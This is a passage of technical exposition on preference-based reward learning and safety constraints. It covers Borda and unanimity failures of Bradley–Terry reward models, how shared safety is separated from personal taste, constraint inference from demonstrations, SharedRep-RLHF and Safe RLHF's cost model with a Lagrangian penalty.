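In the example with three destinations, B beats A because C appears in the comparisons as often as A and B do. If trajectories to C rarely appear, the result depends almost entirely on the direct vote between A and B, which A wins by 60 to 40. The winner changes even though everyone's preferences stay the same and C is nobody's first choice.

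Missing pairs can even reverse a unanimous judgement. Take four options, W, X, Y and Z, and three groups of equal size:

| Group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y, W, X, Z |
| 2 | W, X, Z, Y |
| 3 | Z, Y, W, X |

All three groups prefer W to X. But suppose the developer collects labels only for W against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. Two thirds of the raters prefer Y to W, two thirds prefer Z to Y, and two thirds prefer X to Z. Each result puts the preferred option 0.69 points above the other, so X ends up 2.1 points above W. The reward model then predicts that 89% of people would choose X over W, when none would. If all six pairs had appeared equally often, W would have had a Borda count of 0.625 and X 0.375.

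Raters who all put safety first are partly protected from this. Any chain of comparisons that leads from a safe trajectory to an unsafe one must include a comparison between a safe trajectory and an unsafe one. All the raters prefer the safe one in that comparison, so the model learns a very large reward gap between the two, which a few contested comparisons elsewhere in the chain can't offset.

The protection fails if another comparison in the chain is also unanimous. Suppose people often compare a robot that stands still with one that reaches its target safely, and occasionally compare the successful robot with one that drove through a hazard. Both the stationary and the reckless robot lose every time, and nobody compares them with each other. With the usual penalty on large scores, the model gives the stationary robot the lower score because it lost more often, although every rater would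 have preferred it to the reckless one.

A neural network might still get this right by learning about hazards from other comparisons. The more direct remedy is to collect pairs that compare dull but safe behaviour with effective but dangerous behaviour. Lin and Brown make such pairs more likely by drawing from a pool that mixes trajectories from agents trained with the safety penalty and agents trained without it.

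### When options cannot have separate scores

So far, each option has had its own score. A real reward model has to score answers and movements it has never seen, so it computes each score from the option's features, and changing one option's score changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can be enough to reverse a unanimous ranking, even if every rater compares every pair.

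Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Each rater also has a linear reward, with their own weights. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, Pareto optimality (or unanimity) requires the combined ranking to put $a$ above $b$ if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$. Every standard voting method meets this requirement, including the Borda count, and Lin and Brown's guarantee that safe beats unsafe depends on it. Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate it.

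Their construction uses six options. The example below keeps their arrangement, adds numbers, and treats the options as chatbot answers with two features, detail and accuracy. Answers P, Q and R are far apart on these features, and each has a near copy. Two thirds of the raters (group 1) give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 4. The other third (group 2) dislike detail, with a weight of −1, and ignore accuracy.

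| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.94 |
| P′ | 1.99 | 1 | 5.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Q′ | 0.99 | 1 | 4.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The groups disagree about 14 of the 15 possible pairs. In the remaining pair, both prefer R′ to R, group 1 because R′ is slightly more accurate and group 2 because it is slightly less detailed. The fitted reward nevertheless ranks R above R′.

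The 14 contested pairs cause this. The best fit to them gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and accuracy a weight of zero, because detail alone reproduces the votes as well as a Bradley–Terry model can. To rank R′ above R, accuracy would need more than twice the weight of detail. Such weights would also change the score gaps between R and the answers P and Q, making the fit to the contested votes worse. They would hardly reduce the loss on the unanimous pair, because R and R′ are nearly identical and their scores stay close under any reasonable weights. Including the unanimous pair therefore moves the weights only to about 0.46 for detail and 0.01 for accuracy.

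(The published proof gives group 1 weights of 1 and 1, under which its members would actually prefer R to R′. The slip is harmless, since other weights, such as those in the table, produce the ranking that the proof needs.)

In the same example, the fitted reward also fails a requirement that sounds weaker, called pairwise majority consistency. Group 1 is a majority, and a linear reward can reproduce its complete ranking, so Ge and colleagues argue that the fitted reward should agree with that ranking. The Borda count can also violate this requirement, even with separate scores for all options, as the example with three destinations showed.

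*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalizes a large gap in either direction, because a large gap gives the losing side's votes a probability near zero. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small. Within that limit, the fit favors directions that come up in many comparisons and pairs whose features lie far apart, because these reduce the loss most. A unanimous pair with a small difference in features has little influence on the weights.

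A car that passes a cyclist at a safe distance and a car that touches the cyclist may follow almost the same path. If the features describe only the path, the two trajectories will have similar feature values, though no rater would confuse them. A feature that records collisions would separate them clearly and make the reward model less likely to reverse the raters' preference between them.

### Larger reward models

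Neural reward models are not linear in their input, but their last step often is linear. The network turns an answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer computes their weighted sum. If a developer freezes the rest of the network and trains only the final layer, the result of Ge and colleagues applies directly, as long as the raters' preferences are also linear in those numbers. But developers often train the whole network, and then the numbers themselves can change so that the model ranks a pair of answers the way all the raters do.

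A more flexible reward does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy first show this for polynomials, which can curve, unlike a linear reward. For any maximum degree, they construct a set of options on which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference.

The simplest case, degree 1, needs only four options. Suppose two thirds of the votes go to the more helpful answer and one third go to the more harmless one. The first answer scores zero on both qualities. The second is very slightly better on both, so every vote favours it over the first. The other two are much more helpful but even more harmful:

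| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | slightly above 0 | slightly above 0 |
| Third | 1.52 | −2.04 |
| Fourth | 1.88 | −2.75 |

The fitted reward is close to minus the sum of the two qualities. It gives the third and fourth answers about 0.5 and 0.9 points, which matches the votes, because most voters want helpfulness and in these answers it comes with a larger amount of harm. But this reward falls whenever either quality rises, so it wrongly scores the second answer below the first. The model has applied a pattern that holds among the distant answers to a pair where it does not hold.

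A polynomial of degree 2 could correct this, so Hollender and Kraiczy add more options until it no longer can. Their construction uses 8 options for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They extend the result to small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of 2 or more and a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. The number of options grows roughly with the cube of the width.

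These proofs fix the size of the model before choosing the options. They show that no fixed size in these families guarantees unanimity, but they don't show how often a trained reward model violates it. Modern reward models have many layers and far more parameters than the networks in the proof, and real answers aren't chosen to make them fail. However, the Borda theorem requires a separate score for each answer, and a reward model can't meet that requirement because it has to score many more answers than it has parameters. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and as a way of comparing methods.

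### Attempts to enforce unanimity

An obvious fix is to penalise the reward model for disagreeing with the majority on a pair, instead of for disagreeing with each voter. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency. But neither this nor any other linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair restores unanimity, because such a rule treats a vote of 51 to 49 like a vote of 100 to 0.

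They therefore propose a rule that protects unanimous pairs explicitly. It first rules out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, then fills the places from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some linear reward could put there and picks the one that beats the most rivals by majority vote. The rule meets both requirements, and a computer can apply it efficiently. But it needs to know which pairs are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair. Its guarantee also assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each rater's ranking, which is unlikely for real people.

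Two papers from 2026 try to stay closer to ordinary training. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the two options in each pair are always the same distance apart. Neither common directions nor distant pairs can then dominate the fit. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. No real dataset is this even, so the result is best read as a reason to curate or reweight comparisons. As with missing pairs, the choice of comparisons matters even if the raters' opinions are fixed.

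Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep the data and loosen the reward. Suppose three answers have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them upwards or downwards but can never put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues allow a correction to each answer's score, called slack. With a weight of 1, adding 1.001 points to the middle answer lifts it just above the answer at 2. Their program finds the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous pair and as many majorities as possible. (Majorities can run in a circle, in which case some of them have to give way, but the program never sacrifices a unanimous pair.)

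The corrections only exist for answers in the dataset, so for a new answer the deployed system has to rely on the linear part, which may again contradict unanimous preferences. A second version of the program reduces this problem by penalizing the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, it produced only 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences combined than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

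The rule of Ge and colleagues and the program of Nasipuri and colleagues also require knowing which pairs are unanimous, and preference data seldom contain enough labels per pair to tell. If 20% of people would dissent on a pair, three randomly chosen raters will still all side with the majority about half of the time. But with hundreds of raters, hardly any pair would be strictly unanimous, since one careless click is enough to break unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, and they consider unanimity a more realistic requirement when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a crowd.

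## Can the shared part be told apart from personal taste?

Preference labels alone cannot separate the shared part from personal taste. The labels depend only on each rater's total reward, and many different splits into a shared and a personal part give the same totals. To identify the safety part, a method needs further assumptions or information, such as the assumption that unsafe behavior carries a penalty too large for any personal goal to outweigh, or knowledge of what each person was trying to do. Variety among people or tasks then helps, because it rules out many wrong explanations of why people avoid something.

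### Many splits fit the same labels

Take any function $f(s,a)$ that does not depend on the rater. Adding it to the shared component and subtracting it from every user-specific component changes nothing:

$$r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a) = \big[r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) - f(s,a)\big] + \big[r_{\text{share}}(s,a) + f(s,a)\big].$$

Each rater's total stays the same, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the labels do too.

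Of the three invented clips from the square map, only C enters a hazard. The north-east rater's totals for A, B and C were 5, 0 and −2, and the south-west rater's were 0, 5 and −10. Each row of the table splits these totals differently between the shared part and personal taste.

| Split | Shared part (A, B, C) | North-east rater's own part | South-west rater's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard penalty | 0, 0, −10 | 5, 0, 8 | 0, 5, 0 |
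| Nothing shared | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, −2 | 0, 5, −10 |
| Shared liking for C | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 0, −10 | 0, 5, −18 |
| Average of the two raters | 2.5, 2.5, −6 | 2.5, −2.5, 4 | −2.5, 2.5, −4 |

The third row is absurd, but no label from either rater could rule it out. In that row, both raters share a fondness for the hazardous clip, and each also has a private dislike of it that is strong enough to outweigh the fondness.

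The choice of split matters when someone reuses the shared part. Suppose a new task gives 1 point for each step near the middle of the map, and clips A, B and C have 1, 2 and 6 such steps. With the shared hazard penalty added, the clips score 1, 2 and −4, so the safe clip B scores highest. If the split leaves nothing in the shared part, the scores are 1, 2 and 6, so clip C scores highest and the robot drives through the hazard.

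Apart from a constant for each rater, the labels do reveal how the raters differ. In every row, the north-east rater's totals minus the south-west rater's are 5, −5 and 8. One could therefore define the shared part, by convention, as the crowd's average, as in the last row. Clip B also wins the new task under that convention, with 4.5 points. But the average depends on who is in the crowd. With nine north-east raters for every south-west rater, the convention treats the majority's preference for its corner as a value everyone holds. The shared part becomes 4.5, 0.5 and −2.8, and the scores on the new task become 5.5, 2.5 and 3.2. The robot now picks A, which serves the new task less well than B, and the hazardous clip C ranks above the safe clip B.

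### Shared tastes

Even a perfect method for finding what people have in common might not find safety. If every rater likes a fast robot, the liking for speed is as much a part of the shared component as the avoidance of hazards. Lin and Brown proved that a single reward model preserves any ranking on which all raters agree, whatever their reasons. Reusing the learned reward for a robot that carries hot coffee would therefore reward that robot for hurrying. Likewise, if all of a chatbot's raters lean towards long answers, a reward learned from them would favour long answers even on a new task that calls for one line.

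Lin and Brown's simulated raters share only the safety penalty, so the experiments can't show whether a method would separate safety from a shared taste.

The opposite error is also possible, because a danger that only some raters recognise ends up in the user-specific part, however serious it is. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, a search for common ground would drop the objection that most of the Black raters raised.

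### Assumptions that single out safety

Lin and Brown's theory identifies safety as the shared component by assuming that this component consists only of the penalty $K$ on unsafe steps, and that $K$ exceeds $2LR$, the most that personal goals can add to the difference between two trajectories of $L$ steps. These assumptions make all raters prefer safe trajectories and rule out most other ways to split the shared part from the personal part. The "nothing shared" row, for example, would require a personal dislike of 10 points for a single step in the hazard, but personal goals on this map are worth at most 1 point per step.

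Under the assumptions, each rater's totals fall into two bands. A safe trajectory scores between $-LR$ and $LR$, while an unsafe one scores at most $-K + LR$, which is below $-LR$. A gap therefore separates the bands, and the same trajectories fall in the lower band for every rater.

The size of the gap between safe and unsafe options is hard to judge from labels. If all raters choose the safe option, their votes are the same whether the penalty for the unsafe one is 100 or 10,000. A learner may have only people's rankings of the trajectories, and then it has to infer where in the ranking the unsafe ones begin.

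A varied crowd helps tell the shared part apart from personal taste. In the earlier example, the raters all put safety first but disagree about whether the robot should go to destination A or B. The A group ranks the trajectories safe A, safe B, unsafe A, unsafe B. From this ranking alone, the boundary between acceptable and unsafe could lie in any of three places. If it came right after safe A, then going to B at all would count as unsafe. The B group ranks them safe B, safe A, unsafe B, unsafe A. Only the boundary after the two safe trajectories leaves the same trajectories above it in both rankings.

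Using varied raters can only rule out tastes that differ among them. If all the raters cared more about speed than about the destination, both groups would rank the fast safe trajectories above the slow safe ones, and a boundary between fast and slow would also fit both rankings. Adding more destinations would not rule out that boundary. The developer would need some raters who don't mind a slow robot, or some other evidence that being slow is not dangerous. The choice of clips also matters, because if every hazard in them lies on gravel, a dislike of gravel explains the labels as well as a dislike of hazards does.

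### Several tasks instead of several people

The same reasoning works with demonstrations, in which an expert performs a task instead of comparing clips. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) posed the problem of learning a constraint that holds across tasks. For example, a self-driving car has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Their method samples trajectories that would have done the task better than the expert's did. If the expert was close to optimal, each of these must pass through somewhere unsafe. The method then uses optimisation to look for an unsafe region consistent with both the safe demonstrations and the better trajectories that the expert didn't take.

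Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this into a more general method that works with neural networks and ordinary reinforcement learning. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether making a sandwich or clearing the table. The learner receives the expert's demonstrations and each task's reward function. Knowing the task reward removes the ambiguity of the split, because no part of that reward can be mistaken for the shared component.

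The method is a game between two optimisation procedures, a policy player and a constraint player:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the known reward, $c$ is a candidate constraint that assigns a cost to states and actions, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that cost. $J(\pi, g)$ is the expected total of $g$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy.

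Suppose an expert walks around a flower bed although the shortest route leads through it. The policy player first trains a policy to maximise reward, and it cuts through the flowers. The constraint player then looks for the cost function on which the learner's policies exceed the expert by the most, and puts a cost on the flower bed. The policy player then trains a new policy that may incur no more of this cost than the expert does. If the new policy takes another shortcut that the expert avoided, the next constraint penalises that too.

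Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly any more than the expert does. That constraint may still differ from the true one, because two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well.

With a single task, the learner tends to choose a constraint that is far too strict. Reinforcement learning often keeps some randomness in a policy, so the learner occasionally reaches every place it can, including places the expert never visits. The constraint player can therefore widen the difference between the two by penalizing every place the expert didn't visit. If the expert's demonstration goes to the north-east corner of the robot's map, the south-west corner may be forbidden only because the expert had no reason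 to go there. This does little harm on the original task, but it makes a new task in the south-west impossible.

Kim and colleagues address this by learning one constraint across several tasks in the same environment, each with its own reward and expert. The game then adds up the difference between expert and learner over all tasks, and the constraint player may choose only constraints that count every expert as safe. If even one expert goes to the south-west corner, the player cannot choose a constraint that forbids going there.

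To identify the constraint everywhere, Kim and colleagues need as many experts as there are combinations of state and action. Each expert must be optimal at its task and able to get more reward by breaking the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. A grid with 100 cells and four possible moves would require 400 such experts. They consider this goal too strong, since a learner only needs to know the constraint in places it might reach while doing its tasks.

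Their more practical theorem assumes that tasks come at random from some distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the length of a task. With enough tasks, the learner's policies are almost as safe and as successful as the experts' on average over new tasks from the same distribution, though an unusual task could still lead to an unsafe policy.

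### From one demonstration to a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The expert kept to a speed limit in one experiment and stayed on one side of a diagonal line in the other. The learner saw 20 demonstrations and considered only simple linear constraints. For the speed limit, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten. For the line, it fell from 0.052 to 0.000. An adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the line. Kim and colleagues had to replace that method's original sampling procedure, which would have been infeasible on tasks with over 1,000 steps, so these errors are weak evidence of how well the original method works on the smaller problems it was meant for.

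A single task was enough here because the learner was given the form of the constraint and had only to find its position. In the second set of experiments, the ant had to cross a maze with walls it could walk through, at a cost of 1 for each step inside a wall. There were ten tasks, each with a different goal on the right-hand side. The learner was no longer given the form of the constraint, which was now a neural network that could mark any part of the maze as forbidden.

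A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and either averaging them or taking the highest cost that any of them assigned to each place also failed to recover the maze. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls. The learner's policies matched the experts in reward and violations after a single round, well before the map of the walls was accurate. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that a learner can behave safely without knowing the whole constraint.

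The combined networks failed because each one had learned to forbid whatever its own expert had no reason to do, and combining them afterwards could not undo that. The learner needs varied demonstrations while it is learning the constraint. However, Kim and colleagues tested the learner only on ten goals for which it had demonstrations. Their experiment therefore shows that several tasks help to find the walls, but only the theorem supports the claim about new tasks.

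A crowd's preferences resemble this setting, with each rater's corner in place of a task, except that nobody knows the corners. Kim and colleagues discuss a concurrent method by Lindner and others that does not need task rewards. It treats any behaviour the experts haven't shown as unsafe, and lets the learner only mix the demonstrated trajectories. This is cautious, but Kim and colleagues point out that the learner may do very badly on a new task that needs something the experts never did.

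### Rankings that include unsafe behaviour

Safe demonstrations contain no examples of unsafe behaviour, and so no information about which kinds are worse. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, inferred constraints from a ranking that covers both safe and unsafe trajectories. (Brown is also the co-author of the crowd-preference paper.) They, too, assume that the ordinary task reward is known. The complete reward in a state $s$ is

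$$r(s) = (\mathbf{w}_n + \mathbf{c} \circ \mathbf{w}_p)^\top \phi(s).$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ lists features of the state, such as whether the robot is inside a certain region. Their known weights in the task are in $\mathbf{w}_n$, and the unknown penalties are in $\mathbf{w}_p$. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ has a 1 for each feature that is a constraint and a 0 for the others, and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

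The expert does not have to compare every pair. It is enough to sort the trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups, this produces 10,800 comparisons. The expert also gives a rough idea of the distances between the groups, for example that the step from bad to very bad is four times as large as the step from good to bad. The method builds these distances into the Bradley–Terry formula as a margin $m$:

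$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta \bar r_i - \beta \bar r_j - m)}},$$

where $\bar r$ is a trajectory's average reward per step and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With a margin of 2.9, which Papadimitriou and Brown used between bad and very bad trajectories in one experiment, the better trajectory needs a lead 2.9 points larger (after scaling) to reach the same probability as without a margin. Fitting the ranking therefore pushes the two groups further apart. This supplies what unanimous labels leave out, namely how much worse one violation is than another.

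To find the constraints, the software repeatedly makes a small random change, either switching one feature's constraint on or off or adjusting one penalty. It keeps every change that makes the expert's ranking more probable and some that make it less probable. Each attempt only requires rescoring existing trajectories, whereas Kim and colleagues' game requires training a new policy every time.

Papadimitriou and Brown tried this on a point that moves across a map with two forbidden regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. Even without margins, the method correctly identified the two features that were constraints. A version without the on–off switches also assigned penalties to features that should have had none. Adding the margins brought the estimated penalties much closer to the true ones.

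They also compared their method with an earlier technique that infers constraints from demonstrations alone. In tests with two simulated walking robots, crossing an invisible line brought a penalty, and the learner had to infer where the line was.

| Robot | Position of the line | Squared error, earlier technique | Squared error, ranked groups | Computing time, earlier technique | Computing time, ranked groups |
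|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 69.7 | 0.07 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Ant | 10 | 103.4 | 0.20 | 6.3 hours | 0.9 hours |

A squared error of 69.7 means that the earlier technique typically missed by about 8.3 units when the line was 8 units away. It placed the line near the start, which again forbids almost everything. But the comparison favours the ranking method, which received 100 trajectories marked as good and 100 marked as bad because they crossed the line. The earlier technique received 200 demonstrations, all presented as good, although some crossed the line.

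Rankings like these work almost like separate safety labels. The task is the same throughout and its reward is known, so the penalty should explain whatever the reward doesn't explain in the ranking. A crowd's labels are harder to interpret, because a rater may reject a clip for where it ends up, for its danger, or for both.

### Learning features that groups have in common

A third approach looks for features shared by the preferences of groups whose goals nobody knows in advance. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) developed it for language models in *SharedRep-RLHF*, to help minorities that supply few labels. It builds on MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimises the policy for the worst-off group. If that group is small, its reward model has too little data to be accurate.

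Mukherjee and colleagues instead let the groups share most of the reward model. The reward of group $u$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u.$$

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ is a language model's numerical description of the prompt and answer. The matrix $B$ turns this description into scores for $K$ traits and is the same for everybody. Each group has its own nonnegative weights $w_u$, which sum to 1. If the traits are brevity and cheerfulness, for example, one group might have weights 1 and 0 and another 0.3 and 0.7. The software uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit $B$ to all the labels and each group's weights to that group's labels. This requires knowing each rater's group or sorting the raters into groups beforehand.

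Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the fitted rewards. For separate reward models, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from the group, and for the shared model it shrinks with the square root of the total. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 labels, that is a tenfold difference. But the bound for the shared model can't be right for very small groups, because a group's weights can only be learned from its own labels, and a single label barely constrains them, however many labels everyone else supplies. A more defensible argument for the shared model is that the minority's labels are needed to fit only 2 or 16 weights in the experiments, instead of hundreds of numbers for a separate reward model.

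Mukherjee and colleagues also state a theorem that the shared model eventually leads to a strictly better policy, provided the two methods produce different policies. The theorem assumes that every reward the model can represent clearly distinguishes the answers to at least one prompt. But their definition of these rewards includes one that gives every answer zero points, so the assumption can't hold as written. The theorem needs a restriction that excludes such rewards.

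The experiments are better evidence. In one, a small language model completed film reviews, and in the other, a model solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program simulated two groups of raters, and the extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives the scoring rules. For reviews, the majority's scores depended only on conciseness, while the minority's depended 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on conciseness. For mathematics, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was for brevity in the majority's scores and for a Socratic style, which develops the solution through guiding questions, in the minority's. The table shows how well the final policies served the minority.

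| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True scores known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

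Sharing helped at every tested proportion for reviews, and for mathematics when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. At 15% and 20%, separate models did slightly better on mathematics. The largest difference was when the minority supplied 5% of the data. Under the minority's scoring rule, the shared model's answers beat those of a policy trained on the true scores in 25% of cases, while the separate models' answers did so in 5%. An unlucky training run probably explains part of that gap, since the separate models did better when the minority supplied only 1% of the data. The reported margins of error, at most 0.004 for mathematics, are too small to explain the drop between 1% and 5%.

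So groups that disagree can still help one another's reward models, but the traits they share in these experiments are not about safety. In the film reviews, they share a liking for short answers, which is purely a matter of taste. Correct arithmetic is closer to a common standard, but the method handles it the same way. It doesn't name the traits or treat any of them as a rule that other goals can't outweigh. Since each group's reward is a weighted average, a group can always trade one trait against another.

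The traits are not unique either. Mukherjee and colleagues expect a trait that everyone shares to show up as similar weights across groups. In the example with brevity and cheerfulness, the weights of 1 and 0.3 on brevity suggest some common ground. Replacing cheerfulness with a combined trait that is 30% brevity and 70% cheerfulness changes one group's weights to 1 on brevity and 0 on the combined trait, and the other group's to 0 and 1. Each group still gives every answer the same score, but the weights no longer have anything in common.

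## What is gained by asking people about safety separately?

If people answer a separate question about safety, a developer doesn't have to guess which part of a preference concerns danger. The developer can then set a safety limit and train the model for helpfulness or task success within it. In tests, models trained this way behaved more safely than models trained on a single overall preference, though the evidence for robots and cars is limited. Separate labels cost more, however, and people still disagree about what counts as harm.

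### Two questions about each pair of answers

The best-known method of this kind is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University. Crowdworkers judged a chatbot's answers in two stages. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.

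One prompt in the paper asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. If workers were asked only which answer is better overall, they would have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and two workers who agree on both comparisons might still choose differently.

Dai and colleagues tested whether separate questions help by also collecting labels with a single overall question. Workers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If all three figures describe choices between two answers, random choices would agree half the time, and the chance-corrected values are about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33. Separating the questions raised agreement, but workers agreed less about safety than about helpfulness.

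A wider crowd would probably agree even less, because the firm that supplied the workers tested about 200 candidates and kept only the 70 whose answers matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key.

### A cost model with a zero point

Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. They fitted a second network, the cost model, to the harmlessness rankings, so that more harmful answers get higher scores. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they can't show where harm begins. The safe and unsafe marks supply this missing boundary. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

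$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $s$ is $+1$ for an answer marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it, as if the workers had compared each answer with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe.

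For example, if the detailed answer about serial killers has a cost of 2 and the refusal has a cost of −1, the total loss is 0.49. Raising both costs by 3 leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the refusal's cost is now positive when it should be negative, and the loss rises to 2.18.

In tests on data from the whole project, a cost model of this kind matched the workers' safe/unsafe labels for 86% of answers and their harm rankings for 70% of pairs. Both types of label were useful, since training improved harmlessness much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safe/unsafe classifier as the cost.

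### A penalty that adjusts itself

The aim of training is the most helpful policy whose answers all have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0.$$

$R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $d$ sets how strict the cost limit is. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

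To enforce the limit, the software subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. It trains the policy on $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the weight as training proceeds:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C}_k + d),$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ controls the speed. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy is safer than it needs to be. The table uses the settings from the third round of the project ($d = 3$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting weight of 1) with invented average costs.

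| Update | Average cost | Amount above the limit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

If a harmful answer has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, the harmful answer scores higher at first, 4 to 3. The refusal scores higher once the weight on cost exceeds 1.33, which happens at the second update.

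A limit on the average cost lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, so a policy that gives a harmful answer one time in ten could satisfy the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a limit of this kind an "expected safety constraint" and lists two other methods from 2024 that use it.

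### Results with an early chatbot

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot with little protection against harmful requests, and ran the whole procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke the latest model into harmful answers and added the prompts that worked. On the team's own evaluation prompts, workers marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's.

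Helpfulness improved as well. In comparisons by human judges, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer its answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

For comparison, the team ran ordinary RLHF on the single-question labels from the first round. This also made the model much more helpful, but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

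Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the multiplier. Models trained with very low or very high weights did well on one goal but poorly on the other, and GPT-4 judged even those trained with moderate weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the Safe RLHF model. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would have the same best policy, so much of the benefit probably comes from finding a good weight without trial and error.

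These results date from 2023 and concern single answers from a model with 7 billion parameters. They show that the method can remove most harmful answers from a model that gives many of them, but not how much safer it would make a modern chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests.

### A test before release

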